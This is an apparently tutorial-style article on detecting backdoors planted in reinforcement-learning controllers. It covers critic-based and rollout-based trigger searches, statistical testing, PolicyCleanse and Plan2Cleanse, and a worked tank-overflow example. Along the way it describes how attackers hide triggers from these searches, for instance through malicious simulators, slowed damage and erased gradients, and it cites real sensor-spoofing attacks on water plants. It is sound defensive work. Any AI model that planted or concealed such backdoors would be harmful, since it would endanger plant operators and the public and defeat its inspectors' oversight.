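| Game | TrojDRL backdoor | InfrectroRL backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | 20.0 | −19.9 |
| Breakout | 275.0 | 16.9 |
| Space Invaders | 548.0 | 263.5 |

Vyas and colleagues argue that the defences failed because they look for triggers mainly in the observations. The unpoisoned critic is another likely reason BIRD failed. The final returns don't show whether BIRD found the wrong trigger or found the right one and failed to remove it.

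A gradient search on actions would also work poorly, because q is exactly zero until the trigger is almost complete. But on a small controller, the inspector can easily test every trigger of this kind. Each of the tank's three readings is either untouched, at its lower limit or at its upper limit, so there are only 26 combinations to test. With 20 readings, there are 800 combinations that change one or two of them. The inspector can also check the weights for a first-layer neuron that depends on only a few readings.

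Vyas and colleagues' other attack, TrojanentRL, replaces the rollout buffer, the software component that stores experience during training. The malicious buffer alters observations and rewards, so a critic trained on its data should mark the trigger. But retraining the policy with the same software would plant the backdoor again, so BIRD's repair can work only if the inspector uses software from a trusted source.

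### Backdoors from a malicious simulator

Daze, the simulator attack by Rathbun and colleagues, leaves the reward function unchanged. In the mathematical version, training continues after the target action as if the policy had taken its normal action in the normal state, so the value of complying is exactly the normal value, V(s). In the practical version, the simulator returns the untriggered observation without advancing the simulation. This uses one step, so with a discount factor of 0.99 the predicted return is about 1% lower, apart from any reward for that step.

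A policy loses more reward by disobeying the trigger than by obeying it, because random actions follow. These last longer the further the policy was from the target action, up to 16 steps in Rathbun and colleagues' main tests if each actuator ranges from −1 to 1. The critic therefore learns that triggered observations are worth no more than normal ones. Adding the trigger doesn't raise the objective in BIRD's search, and the penalty on size lowers it slightly, so the search should favor no change.

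This gap is particularly important for continuous control. Rathbun and colleagues compared Daze with versions of two reward-poisoning attacks that they had adapted to continuous actions. They counted the trigger as successful if every actuator came within 0.2 of its target:

| Task | Daze | TrojDRL, adapted | SleeperNets, adapted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% |
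| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% |

Most of the attacks that should leave a trace in the critic failed, while the one that shouldn't leave a trace worked reliably. The table therefore shows that an attacker doesn't need reward poisoning. It doesn't show that continuous controllers resist reward poisoning, because better adaptations of it might work just as reliably.

Daze still leaves information in an action-value critic. With the trigger present, this critic rates the target action about as highly as normal behaviour. Without the trigger, it gives the same action a low rating in any state where the action is harmful. An inspector could therefore search for a change that maximises

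Q(s + Δ, a) − Q(s, a), with a = π(s + Δ)

This measures how much the change improves the critic's rating of the action. It should favour triggers from both Daze and reward bonuses, although it shares BIRD's weakness for changes that make the state look healthier. It also needs a critic that rates actions, and PPO, the algorithm in Rathbun and colleagues' main tests, normally trains only a state-value critic. TD3 does train a critic that rates actions, and they found Daze even more effective against it, with at least 99.5% success on the same three tasks.

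### Using the critic to estimate harm

The inspector can avoid the poisoned-critic premise altogether by giving the changed observation to the policy and the true one to the critic. The search then minimises

E[Q(s, π(T(s)))] + λ·size(T)

and looks for a small change that makes the policy choose actions with a low predicted return in the real state. This works for any backdoor that does visible harm, whether it came from altered rewards, edited weights or a malicious simulator. A false level reading no longer fools the critic, because the critic receives the true level.

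The inspector can train this critic in a trusted simulator, so the supplier cannot withhold or replace it. The training rollouts must include some random actions. Otherwise the training data will lack actions that the policy normally avoids, which are the ones the critic has to evaluate during the search.

Natural weaknesses in the policy also score well. The method works better for triggers made of false sensor readings than for triggers that are real states of the plant. In the traffic attacks, for example, the trigger is a real state of the car and the vehicle ahead of it. The inspector's rollouts would rarely visit that state, so the critic's prediction there would be unreliable.

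Q also measures the return lost when the policy takes one wrong action and then behaves normally. For the tank, this loss is almost zero. The differences in Q may therefore be smaller than the critic's errors. If so, the inspector has to simulate the policy for many steps with the change in place.

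## Scoring candidates by simulated operation

One changed action is weak evidence of a backdoor because the control loop can correct its effect. If a self-driving car wrongly accelerates for a moment, the policy can detect that the gap ahead has shrunk and slow the car down. But a small error that persists can do serious damage. A car that travels 0.1 metres per second faster than the car in front closes the gap by 6 metres in a minute. To find out whether a candidate trigger causes a brief error or a lasting one, the inspector has to simulate the policy for many steps.

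### The score

Let ξ stand for everything that fixes a rollout apart from the candidate, meaning the starting state and the random numbers. G(ξ) is the return without the candidate trigger T, and G_T(ξ) is the return with it. The average drop over N rollouts is

D(T) = (1/N) Σᵢ [G(ξᵢ) − G_T(ξᵢ)]

A large positive D means the candidate does harm. BIRD's score φ is the same difference with the opposite sign, divided by a range of rewards.

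The return can hide harm. With a discount factor of 0.99, a crash after 500 steps has less than 1% of the weight of a crash at the start, so the inspector should add up the rewards without discounting. If the reward is negative at every step, for example to penalise energy use, a crash that ends the episode early can raise the return.

Scoring candidates by the time until the plant violates a safety limit avoids both problems. Many rollouts will end without a violation and give only a lower bound on that time, so it is simpler to compare the share of rollouts that violate the limit within a fixed period. *Plan2Cleanse* uses similar tests in two of its environments, where a candidate counts as a trigger if it makes a simulated humanoid fall or cuts a phone's previously stable connection to a wireless network.

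### Setting up the rollouts

The starting states affect both the chance of activating a backdoor and the damage it does. *Backdoor Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Guo, Li and Liu, 2022) reports that the planted triggers in its two-player games worked from only about 70% of starting states. If a trigger lowers the return by 20 units when it works, but works from only a tenth of the starting states, the average drop is 2. The inspector should therefore look at individual rollouts as well as the average, and include start-ups and disturbances among the starting states.

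Harm is also easier to see when the controlled system has little margin. In *Plan2Cleanse*'s wireless simulations, triggers were hardest to find when the phones were close to a base station, because the strong signal masked the damage.

The inspector must also decide when the trigger appears and how long it lasts. Most control policies compute each action from the current observation alone, so they return to normal as soon as a false reading disappears, and the control loop may correct the resulting error before the rollout ends. The backdoored players that Guo and colleagues tested used recurrent networks, which have memory, and could keep failing after the trigger ended. For a policy without memory, it makes sense to try several durations, including the whole rollout. Each duration counts as a separate candidate in the statistics below.

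The right comparison depends on whether the candidate alters the readings or the plant. If it alters the readings, the inspector can compare the same policy with and without the alteration. If it puts the plant into a dangerous state, the return may fall whatever the policy does, so the inspector needs to compare the policy with a clean one that starts from the same state.

Finally, the two rollouts in each comparison should share a starting state and a random seed, so that conditions such as the traffic around a car are the same in both. Setting one seed for the whole program may not be enough, because if the altered rollout uses one extra random number, every later disturbance will differ. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) recommends seeding every random source the experimenter can control, which in a simulator means giving sensor noise and disturbances their own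 generators.

### How many rollouts to run

Returns vary between rollouts, so a small test can show a drop where there is none. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) compared two algorithms that performed equally well on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot. With five training runs of each, they found a significant difference, with a p-value of 0.031.

They analyze variation between training runs, but the same tests apply to rollouts of one finished policy. The conclusion then applies only to that policy, because a thousand rollouts of one clean policy don't measure how much clean policies differ from each other.

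To detect a drop of Δ in returns with standard deviation σ, the number of rollouts needed in each arm (with the candidate and without it) is approximately

n = 2(z_α + z_β)² · σ²/Δ²

The value z_α comes from the significance level, the accepted chance of a false alarm. For a two-sided test at the 5% level, it is 1.96. The value z_β comes from the power, the chance of detecting a real drop of size Δ, and is 0.84 for 80% power. The two values sum to 2.80, so if σ is 10 and Δ is 2, then n = 2 × 2.80² × 25, or about 392 rollouts per arm.

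If a search tests 1,000 harmless candidates at the 5% level, about 50 will look significant by chance. For repeated tests, Colas and colleagues recommend the Bonferroni correction, which divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 1,000 candidates, this lowers the level to 0.005%, which raises z_α to 4.06 and n to about 1,200. Every comparison can use the same rollouts without a trigger, but each candidate needs its own 1,200 rollouts, or 1.2 million in total.

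Paired seeds can reduce this number considerably. If the paired returns have a correlation of 0.9, the difference between them has a standard deviation of 4.5, and about 120 pairs per candidate are enough. The correlation may be much lower if the trigger quickly drives the plant into different states. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* suggests measuring the standard deviation of the difference in a pilot of about ten seeds. If the differences are normally distributed, the number of rollouts needed could still be from half to more than three times the number calculated from the pilot.

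The inspector can also save rollouts by screening. Suppose they run 100 unpaired rollouts for each of the 1,000 candidates, keep the 100 with the lowest average return, and retest those on fresh rollouts. The retest must correct for only 100 tests, so it takes about 930 rollouts per candidate, and the total drops from 1.2 million rollouts to 193,000. However, a trigger that lowers the return by 2 has only a 76% chance of reaching the retest, so the overall chance of confirming it falls to 61%.

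Screening works much better for triggers that do more damage. The table compares the options for 1,000 candidates and excludes the shared rollouts without a trigger.

| Method | Drop in return | Rollouts per candidate | Total rollouts | Chance of confirming the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full test of all | 2 | 1,200 | 1,200,000 | 80% |
| Full test of all, paired seeds | 2 | 120 | 120,000 | 80% |
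| Screen all, retest 100 | 2 | 100, then 930 | 193,000 | 61% |
| Full test of all | 10 | 50 | 50,000 | 80% |
| Screen all, retest 100 | 10 | 20, then 40 | 24,000 | 80% |

The retest must use fresh rollouts because the screening favours candidates whose returns were low by chance. Among 1,000 harmless candidates, the worst will typically appear to lower the return by about 3.2 with 100 rollouts each, or about 7 with 20 rollouts each. Fresh rollouts remove this bias. They also mean that the correction only has to cover the candidates the inspector retests, so there is no need to count every candidate in a search that keeps adjusting them.

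These calculations assume that average returns are roughly normally distributed. Colas and colleagues warn that the distribution of performance can have several peaks, which makes the error rates inaccurate. This happens when a controller either works normally or crashes, and the inspector can then compare crash rates instead. For example, distinguishing a 5% crash rate from a 1% crash rate takes about 280 rollouts per arm at the 5% significance level with 80% power.

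### Training an opponent to find the trigger

Rollouts can guide the search for a trigger as well as test its results. *PolicyCleanse* does this for the two-player games of *BACKDOORL* by training a new opponent to find the trigger moves. The opponent's reward is the negative of the inspected player's. The inspected policy stays fixed, and the search doesn't need its weights.

Each training episode has two phases. In the first, the opponent acts for 10 steps in games between humanoids or 40 steps in a game between four-legged "ants". In the second, it stands still for 50 steps while the program adds up the inspected player's rewards. The opponent then receives a large bonus if the player has failed and a penalty otherwise. A humanoid fails by falling, and an ant fails if its total reward is an outlier, scoring at least 4 on the median-based anomaly index that Neural Cleanse uses.

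The second phase gives the damage time to build up. In tests on backdoored players, the loss of reward was hard to recognise at the first step but clear after about 40. Detection improved as the second phase became longer, and was best at 50 steps.

The search also depends on moves near the trigger having some effect. In an early version of the method, then called TrojanSeeker, Guo and colleagues added random changes to the planted trigger moves and ran each game 1,000 times. The player failed most often after the exact trigger, and its failure rate fell gradually as the changes grew, which they call smooth degradation. The opponent can therefore earn a partial reward for moves that are nearly right and improve them from there, and the search can succeed without recovering the exact trigger.

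*PolicyCleanse* tested 50 backdoored and 50 clean players in each of four games, with 500 random seeds. Each seed fixes the starting conditions for one complete training run of the opponent, and a player counts as backdoored if any run finds a trigger. Within 2,000 training iterations, at least 11.6% of runs found a trigger in backdoored ants and at least 36.6% found one in backdoored humanoids. No run found a trigger in a clean player, so combining the runs classified every player correctly.

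In a separate test, three seeds were enough to detect every backdoor, and a single seed detected about 80% of them in three of the games. Three won't always be enough, because the number needed depends on how often a single run succeeds. If runs are independent and each has an 80% chance of success, three will find the backdoor 99% of the time. At 11.6% per run, three will find it only 31% of the time, and reaching 99% takes 38 runs. The lowest success rates came from players that responded to the trigger by moving randomly or standing still, which lost them fewer games than the usual fast-failing backdoor.

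Some of the failures that perfectly separated backdoored players from clean ones may have come from fragile networks instead of the backdoor. Guo and colleagues gave their backdoored players recurrent networks, while the clean players in three of the four games had feedforward ones. The backdoored players also learned by imitation, unlike the clean ones. Comparing the backdoored players with clean recurrent players trained by imitation would settle the question.

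An attacker can also evade the search by making the damage slower. Guo and colleagues repeatedly adjusted how badly the triggered player performed until PolicyCleanse no longer found the trigger within 5,000 iterations. This worked in all four games, but the backdoor then took 14–59% more steps to make the player fail, and in three games the trigger added little harm. They argue that attackers therefore have little reason to try this. But slow damage could still be worthwhile in an industrial process that runs for days, and 50 steps of observation would miss it.

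### Planning the trigger with a search tree

*Plan2Cleanse* looks for the same kind of trigger without training an opponent. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a planning method that builds a tree of possible move sequences and runs more simulations on the branches that have scored well. Each node is a game state, and each branch is a move the opponent could make from that state.

At each iteration, the program follows the tree to a node and adds a new move. With a fixed probability, it picks the move at random from the whole action space. Otherwise, it picks one from the Voronoi cell of the best move so far, which is the set of moves closer to that best move than to any other move tried. As the program tries more moves, the cell shrinks and the search becomes more precise. This suits continuous actions, where the program can't list all possible moves.

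The program then simulates the rest of the sequence and adds up the player's negated rewards. It updates each earlier move by the rule

Q(s, a) ← r⁻ + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

Here r⁻ is the negated reward for the current step, s′ is the next state, and the maximum is over the follow-up moves a′ already in the tree. If two follow-ups score 5 and 60, the earlier move's score is calculated using the 60. An average would hide a harmful sequence among many harmless ones.

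Taking the maximum also favours lucky results, as the screening does, so *Plan2Cleanse* replays the best sequences before accepting them. In a further test with random noise added to the rewards, detection hardly changed and there were no false alarms in 100,000 episodes. This is a mild test, though, because noise in the rewards doesn't affect how the players move, and a humanoid's fall doesn't depend on its reward.

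The main tests covered a simulated wireless network and two of the games used for PolicyCleanse. In the network, a malicious phone sends a pattern of signal measurements that makes the controller disrupt another phone's connection. The tests used ten backdoored policies in each environment and 500 seeds, with up to 1,000 episodes per seed. The table gives the share of seeds for which each method found at least one trigger. The three network rows differ in how readily the policy responds to its trigger.

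| Environment | Random search | PolicyCleanse | Plan2Cleanse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ants | 0.586 | 0.595 | 0.946 |
| Humanoids | 0.030 | 0.609 | 0.997 |
| Network, high response | 0.013 | 0.949 | 0.936 |
| Network, moderate response | 0.020 | 0.484 | 0.906 |
| Network, minimal response | 0.015 | 0.121 | 0.735 |

Random moves did as well as PolicyCleanse's trained opponent on the ants. *Plan2Cleanse* suggests that an ant's limited range of motion makes it easy to hit a trigger by chance. An inspector should always run a random search for comparison, since it takes little work to set up and shows whether a more elaborate search is helping.

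The outlier rule for ants also calls for some caution. It compares a candidate with 500 random move sequences and accepts the candidate if its anomaly index exceeds 4. If the returns were normally distributed, a harmless random sequence would pass about once in 32,000 tries, so with 1,000 tries per seed, about 3% of seeds would produce a false alarm. The full search found no triggers in clean models, so either the returns have thinner tails than a normal distribution or the replays removed these cases.

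Plan2Cleanse needed an average of 46 simulation steps per trigger for humanoids and 384 for ants, compared with 765 and 1,296 for PolicyCleanse. The first trigger may take much longer than the average, because neighbouring sequences are probably easy to find once the tree contains one that works.

The recovered sequences were only moderately similar to the planted triggers. For humanoids, their average L2 distance from the planted trigger was 2.5, compared with 3.7 for move sequences from clean play. For ants, the distances were 1.9 and 2.4. This is consistent with the smoothness that Guo and colleagues found.

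*Plan2Cleanse* can also use the triggers it finds to protect a policy in operation. When an opponent's move is close to a known trigger, it simulates alternative responses and chooses the best. This raised the backdoored humanoid's win rate under attack from 34.7% to 53.3%. A clean humanoid won 47.0%, so some of the improvement probably comes from planning ahead, which would help any policy. The higher win rate is therefore weak evidence that the search found the right trigger.

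The search can miss rare triggers, and *Plan2Cleanse* recommends repeating it with several seeds. It also needs a score that reflects the damage a trigger causes, but the score can be simple. With only a reward of +1 for winning and −1 for losing, the search still found triggers for almost every seed.

For Atari games, the method instead covers one part of the screen at a time and checks whether the policy's action changes, which locates a patch already on the screen. In one test, it found the correct area in 14 of 15 usable frames. But the frames came from games in which the trigger appeared 10% of the time, and an inspector who has never seen the trigger has no such frames.

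### From moves to sensor values

A sensor trigger usually takes fewer numbers to describe than a series of moves. Ten moves by a humanoid with 17 actuators take 170 numbers, and 60 moves by an ant with eight take 480. A fixed overwrite of one reading takes two numbers, one to identify the reading and one to set its value. An overwrite like this has no sequence to plan, so the tree reduces to a single node, but the Voronoi sampling still works. The inspector tries some values at random and others near the most harmful one found so far.

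Tree search becomes useful again when the trigger is a real state that takes several steps to reach. The inspector can treat whatever disturbs the plant as the opponent. In the traffic attack of Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, the opponent would be the driver in front, and each move would be a change of speed. For the tank, the opponent would be the inflow. Any trigger found this way is a state that the simulated plant can reach, and the search also returns the moves that lead to it.

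Whether smoothness carries over depends on the backdoor. Suppose the trigger region covers a tenth of the range of each of three readings, and so a thousandth of the space. If the policy behaves normally everywhere else, a search gets no guidance until a candidate lands inside the region, and it needs about 3,000 random candidates for a 95% chance of that. If a weaker effect extends over a fifth of each range, about 370 candidates give the same chance of finding a starting point, and the search can then move toward greater damage. The traffic backdoors seem to fade gradually in this way, but InfrectroRL's switch does not. Ashcraft and colleagues also showed that an attacker can make a trigger more selective by training on near misses.

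The absence of false alarms is less likely to carry over. A player can see how an opponent's moves change the game and can respond, but a false reading can hide the state even from a clean policy. The inspector therefore still has to run each harmful candidate on clean policies.

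## A worked search on a tank-level controller

This example uses an invented controller and invented numbers so that readers can check each step by hand. Unlike the tank in earlier examples, this one has its valve on the inlet, so opening the valve raises the water level.

The policy observes two readings, the level h in metres and a temperature T in °C, and sets the valve to

u = clip(0.5 − (h − 2) + b, 0, 1)

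where 0 is shut, 1 is fully open, and clip keeps the result between them. The level changes at 0.02u − 0.01 metres per second, so it rises by 1 centimetre per second with the valve fully open, falls at the same speed with the valve shut, and holds steady with the valve half open. The target level is 2.0 m, and the tank overflows at 2.8 m. In normal operation, the level has a standard deviation of 0.05 m around its target. The temperature averages 50 °C with a standard deviation of 3 °C and has no bearing on the task.

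The attacker's addition is the term

b = max(0, 1 − |T − 68|/2)

which is zero up to 66 °C, climbs to 1 at 68 °C and falls back to zero at 70 °C. As in the traffic attack of Wang, Sarkar and colleagues, the trigger is a range of sensor values. If the temperature is normally distributed, only about one reading in 20 million exceeds 66 °C, so the backdoor would almost certainly stay hidden in an acceptance test.

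Without b, this is a proportional controller, which corrects the level in proportion to its error. Zhang, Mattsson and Wigren (2023), in *Aiding reinforcement learning for set point control*, built a learned controller for a real double water tank by adding a neural network's output to a proportional controller. Here b takes the place of the network. A real network could contain exactly this term, because three ordinary neurons can produce it:

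b = ½ · [max(0, T − 66) − 2·max(0, T − 68) + max(0, T − 70)]

The calculations below start with the level at 2.0 m and the true temperature steady at 50 °C, and they leave out sensor noise.

### Which change is smaller

The valve is half open at the target level, so the formula's output must rise by 0.5 to open it fully. A level reading that is 0.5 m too low raises the output by that amount, as does a temperature reading that is 17 °C too high, because b is 0.5 at 67 °C.

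| Change to the reading | Size in raw units | Size in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|
| Level, −0.5 m | 0.5 | 10 |
| Temperature, +17 °C | 17 | 5.67 |

An inspector who compared the changes in raw units would pick the level change and miss the backdoor. The temperature change is clearly smaller when both are measured in standard deviations. Scaling each reading to run from −1 to 1, as Zhang and colleagues did for their network's inputs, would make the two changes nearly equal. If the level can range from 0 to 2.8 m and the temperature from 0 to 100 °C, the scaled changes are 0.36 for level and 0.34 for temperature.

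### Why the search doesn't find the temperature

Suppose the inspector measures size in standard deviations and searches for the change that maximises

(increase in valve opening) − 0.04 × size

The level change scores 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.10 and the temperature change scores 0.5 − 0.23 = 0.27, so the planted trigger is the better solution. A gradient search that starts from no change still finds the level change. Lowering the level reading by one standard deviation opens the valve by 0.05 and incurs a penalty of 0.04, so the score rises by 0.01. Raising the temperature reading by one standard deviation incurs the same penalty without moving the valve, so the score falls. The search therefore lowers the level reading until the valve is fully open and leaves the temperature reading unchanged.

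A stronger penalty doesn't help. With 0.06 in place of 0.04, the penalty on the level change exceeds its gain, and the search returns no change, even though the temperature trigger would still score 0.16.

This happens because b has zero gradient everywhere below 66 °C. At 50 °C, the gradient doesn't indicate that a higher temperature would matter, and the nearest edge of the region is 5.33 standard deviations away. Starting the search from many different normal observations doesn't help, because practically all of them are in the same zero-gradient range.

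The inspector can instead start from temperatures that normal operation never produces. If the starting points are spread uniformly over 0–100 °C, each has a 4% chance of landing between 66 and 70 °C. *Improving exploration strategies in large dimensions and rate of convergence* (2022) treats such points as independent trials whose chance of success is the target's share of the space. For a chance p per trial, *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* (2024) gives the number needed for a 95% chance of at least one success as

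K ≥ log(0.05) / log(1 − p)

With p = 0.04, K is 74. For a single sensor, evenly spaced values are more efficient. Testing every 3 °C from 0 to 99 °C takes 34 values, and at least one of them must fall within a region 4 °C wide.

The number of restarts grows quickly if the trigger requires several sensors to be in range at once. The table assumes that each must lie within 4% of its range. The last column is for a policy with 51 readings and an inspector who doesn't know which sensors matter, and so tests every possible set of one, two or three. Industrial plants can easily have that many readings. *SRLR* (2025) describes a scaled-down water treatment plant, SWaT, whose recorded data come from 51 sensors and actuators.

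| Sensors in the trigger | Chance per restart | Restarts if the sensors are known | Restarts over all sets from 51 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4% | 74 | 3,774 |
| 2 | 0.16% | 1,871 | 2.4 million |
| 3 | 0.0064% | 46,807 | 975 million |

At 1,000 restarts per second, the counts in the last column take 4 seconds, 40 minutes and 11 days. In principle, the inspector could avoid this growth by drawing all 51 readings at random every time. *Hyperparameter Optimization in Machine Learning* explains that the number of trials needed depends on how many dimensions matter, not on how many there are. But random values for the readings that the task depends on would also change a clean policy's actions, and the inspector would have to distinguish the backdoor's effects from those ordinary reactions.

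The size penalty can reduce the number of restarts. Above 70 °C, b is flat again, but the penalty still pulls the candidate back towards 50 °C. If the steps are small, a search that starts at 85 °C moves down into the trigger region and stops there. Any start between 66 and 100 °C then succeeds, and 8 restarts give a 95% chance of finding the trigger. This works less well with two or three sensors, because all the readings would have to pass through their trigger ranges at the same time.

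Descent can also stall when engineers search for unsafe behaviour in physical systems. *Local Descent for Temporal Logic Falsification of Cyber-Physical Systems (Extended Technical Report)* (Yaghoubi and Fainekos, 2018) combines local descent with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse candidate to escape a poor solution. Where the objective is completely flat, annealing has no more guidance than descent, so for this tank it would be little better than random restarts.

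### From an open valve to an overflow

A search that starts inside the region progresses quickly. Between 66 and 68 °C, b rises by 0.5 per degree, or 1.5 per standard deviation, which easily outweighs the penalty. The search stops at 67 °C, where the valve is fully open. A higher temperature would increase the penalty without opening the valve any further.

This candidate doesn't overflow the tank. As the water rises, the term −(h − 2) gradually closes the valve. The level settles when the valve is back to half open, which happens when h − 2 equals b. At 67 °C, b is 0.5, so the level settles at 2.5 m.

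The tank overflows if the level settles above 2.8 m. By the same rule, this requires b to exceed 0.8, so the temperature reading must lie between 67.6 and 68.4 °C. The smallest shift that overflows the tank is just over 17.6 °C, or 5.87 standard deviations. The overflow range covers only a fifth of the region in which the backdoor affects the valve.

At 68 °C, b is 1 and the overflow happens in two stages. The valve stays fully open until the level reaches 2.5 m, which takes 50 seconds at 1 centimetre per second. The valve then starts to close, and the remaining 0.3 m takes

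50 · ln(0.5/0.2) ≈ 46 seconds

for a total of about 96 seconds.

An inspector who rejected the 67 °C candidate because the tank didn't overflow would have discarded the backdoor after finding it. It's better to continue the search from there and score each rollout by its highest level. At 66.5, 67 and 67.5 °C, the level rises towards 2.25, 2.5 and 2.75 m, so the score keeps improving between 67 and 68 °C even though the initial valve opening no longer changes. One rollout per candidate is enough here because there is no noise, but a real plant would need the repeated rollouts described earlier.

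The rollouts also have to be long enough for the tank to overflow. After 60 seconds at 68 °C, the level is only 2.59 m. Overflow takes longer nearer the edge of the harmful range, for example 227 seconds at 67.62 °C.

### The same controller without the backdoor

Removing b gives a clean policy for comparison that is otherwise identical. The temperature reading then has no effect, but errors in the level reading do the same damage as before.

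| Change to the reading | Standard deviations | With b | Without b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature, +17 °C | 5.67 | Settles at 2.5 m | Stays at 2.0 m |
| Temperature, +18 °C | 6 | Overflows after 96 s | Stays at 2.0 m |
| Level, −0.5 m | 10 | Settles at 2.5 m | Settles at 2.5 m |
| Level, −1.0 m | 20 | Overflows after 96 s | Overflows after 96 s |

The smallest constant level error that causes an overflow is just over 0.8 m, or 16 standard deviations. This is a natural weakness of any controller that relies on a level gauge.

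Attackers can use this weakness without planting a backdoor. *Adversarial Sample Generation for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (2025) reports that researchers carried out 36 attacks on the SWaT plant over four days, including several meant to overflow or drain its tanks. According to *Poisoning Attacks on Cyber Attack Detectors for Industrial Control Systems* (2020), one attack set a level reading below the dangerously low mark to cause an overflow, and another lowered a level reading by 1 millimetre every second.

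The second attack would work on the constructed tank too. The controller keeps adding water to make up for the falling reading, and the tank overflows after about 850 seconds. During that time, the valve never opens beyond 55%, and the reading stays at or above 1.95 m, within one standard deviation of the target. The 67 °C trigger opens the valve fully but doesn't overflow the tank.

A stuck gauge is even simpler. If the level reading freezes at 1.95 m, the valve stays 55% open, the water rises by 1 millimetre per second, and the tank overflows after 800 seconds. The frozen reading is only one standard deviation below the target, so by that measure this natural weakness is much smaller than the planted trigger. The two rankings differ because an offset reading still rises with the water, while a frozen one does not.

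So even when changes are measured in standard deviations, no size threshold separates the planted trigger from the natural weakness for every kind of change. Comparison with the clean controller does separate them, because the clean controller responds to the level changes and ignores the temperature.

### What a trained network would change

The example holds the temperature steady, but a real tank's temperature fluctuates. If its standard deviation were 3 °C, adding 18 °C to every reading would put only about half of them between 66 and 70 °C, and b would average about 0.26. If the temperature fluctuates much faster than the level responds, the tank won't overflow, so the attacker would have to overwrite the reading with 68 °C instead of adding 18 °C.

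The trigger region in a trained network would also be less sharply defined, since many backdoors respond to inputs close to the trigger. The *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* notes that a backdoored model may also behave abnormally on some inputs without the trigger. In image classifiers, *Defending Neural Backdoors via Generative Distribution Modeling* (2019) found that the recovered triggers formed a continuous set, and that many of them worked better than the original. In *Removing the Trigger, Not the Backdoor* (2026), Abad, Franch and colleagues activated image backdoors with patterns visibly different from the planted ones. A temperature backdoor learned in training might therefore respond weakly at 60 °C, or respond to some unrelated combination of readings.

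Such leakage can guide a gradient search only if it outweighs the size penalty. In the tank example, a penalty of 0.04 per standard deviation outweighs any leak that moves the valve by less than 1.3 percentage points per degree. It therefore makes sense to start the search without the penalty and add it once the valve begins to respond.

The inspector also cannot count on leakage. Yan, Mo and colleagues found in *Rethinking Backdoor Detection Evaluation for Language Models* (2024) that training a language model unusually hard on poisoned data removed most of the gradient information in a large neighbourhood around the trigger. The constructed controller may therefore fairly represent a backdoor built by an attacker who expected a gradient search.

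The example's trigger can also appear in a single observation, unlike the move sequences in *Plan2Cleanse*. A tank controller with memory might open its valve only after the temperature had risen to 68 °C and then dropped to 40 °C. Testing one fixed temperature at a time would never find that backdoor, however the values were spaced.

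## Checking whether a recovered trigger was planted

A search returns its best candidate whether or not the policy contains a backdoor. In the tank example, the controller's formula shows which change was planted. With a trained network, the inspector has only a list of changes that make the policy fail, and a search on a clean policy produces such a list too.

### The same optimization as an adversarial attack

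A universal adversarial perturbation is a single change that makes a network go wrong on most inputs. Attackers can find such changes for ordinary networks without planting anything. For a policy, they would look for a change T that minimises

(1/N) Σᵢ ℓ(π(T(sᵢ))) + λ·size(T)

where ℓ is small when the action is the one the attacker wants. An inspector who runs a targeted search minimises the same expression. It depends on the policy's outputs but not on how the policy learned them, so a low value can't show where the weakness came from.

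Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov point out that Neural Cleanse is a search for the smallest adversarial patch, and say the backdoor literature mostly ignored this connection. *BEAGLE* (2023) likewise describes trigger inversion as a search for universal input perturbations.

Clean networks often don't need much larger patches than backdoored ones, although Neural Cleanse relies on that difference. In *EX-RAY*, Liu, Shen and colleagues (2021) describe a clean image classifier that labelled 78% of hummingbird pictures as juncos, another kind of bird, when they added a 25-by-25-pixel patch. The patch resembled a junco's eyes and beak. In *Pick your Poison*, the unplanted trigger that Neural Cleanse recovered for the label "airplane" looked like an airplane.

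Allowing larger triggers leads to more false alarms. Liu and colleagues ran ABS, another detector that searches for patches, on 552 clean networks from a competition. It raised over 400 false alarms when triggers could be as large as 3,200 pixels. A lower limit would have missed some backdoors, because the planted patches in that round of the competition ranged from 85 to 3,200 pixels.

### Natural trojans in TrojAI

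The competition was part of TrojAI, the US programme whose final report Reese and colleagues wrote. Its researchers first called natural weaknesses "natural trojans", but later preferred "natural vulnerabilities" because nobody intends them. They began by listing the clean models that at least half of the competing teams had misclassified, which came to 126 of 1,730 (7%) over 12 rounds. These models tended to have had stronger adversarial training, which teaches a network to resist small disturbances, though not in every round.

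Only 2 of 72 clean test models were on the list in the round that Liu and colleagues examined, yet the group found natural triggers in up to 40% of the clean models it studied. The two figures measure different things, since a model can have a natural trigger that most teams' detectors correctly ignore.

The TrojAI researchers also optimised patches against clean and backdoored traffic-sign classifiers. The smallest patches placed on the signs covered 5–15% of the sign, as the planted triggers did. In backdoored models, some of these patches succeeded on more than 80% of images, and many were rediscoveries of the backdoor. On signs the attacker had targeted, 73% of these successful patches produced the attacker's chosen label. Apart from such rediscoveries, clean and backdoored models were about equally easy to fool, and no such patch succeeded on more than 80% of images, whereas the planted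 triggers worked almost every time.

Reese and colleagues conclude that natural weaknesses did not distort the competition's results, although some were strong enough to cause concern. The 80% figure is unlikely to hold for controllers. Large patches consistently fooled even clean sign classifiers, and a false level reading is equivalent to a large patch because it replaces most of the information the tank policy receives.

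A natural weakness can also depend on a condition in the world. Researchers found that a satellite-photograph classifier's error rate for military facilities differed sharply between pictures taken from 8 to 9 in the morning and all others. A policy could have a similar weakness in some range of ordinary states, which would look like a state-region trigger.

### Six checks on two candidates

The table shows six checks on two candidate triggers from the tank example, in the order an inspector would run them. The first candidate, holding the temperature reading at 68 °C, activates the planted backdoor. The second, making the level reading 1 metre too low, exploits a natural weakness.

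| Check | Temperature reading held at 68 °C | Level reading 1 m too low |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh starting states | Tank overflows every time | Tank overflows every time |
| Independent restarts | Found only from unusual starting temperatures | Level errors found from any normal starting point |
| Fewest channels, then edges | One channel, overflow only from 67.6 to 68.4 °C | One channel, overflow for every error above 0.8 m |
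| Clean policies | No effect | Same overflow |
| Physical plausibility | Hot water or a tampered sensor | Faulty or tampered sensor |
| Unlearning, then a new search | No cost to normal control | Controller would have to ignore its level gauge |

Both candidates cause the same damage, so measuring it can't distinguish them. In the checks below, a candidate passes if it produces the result expected from a planted trigger.

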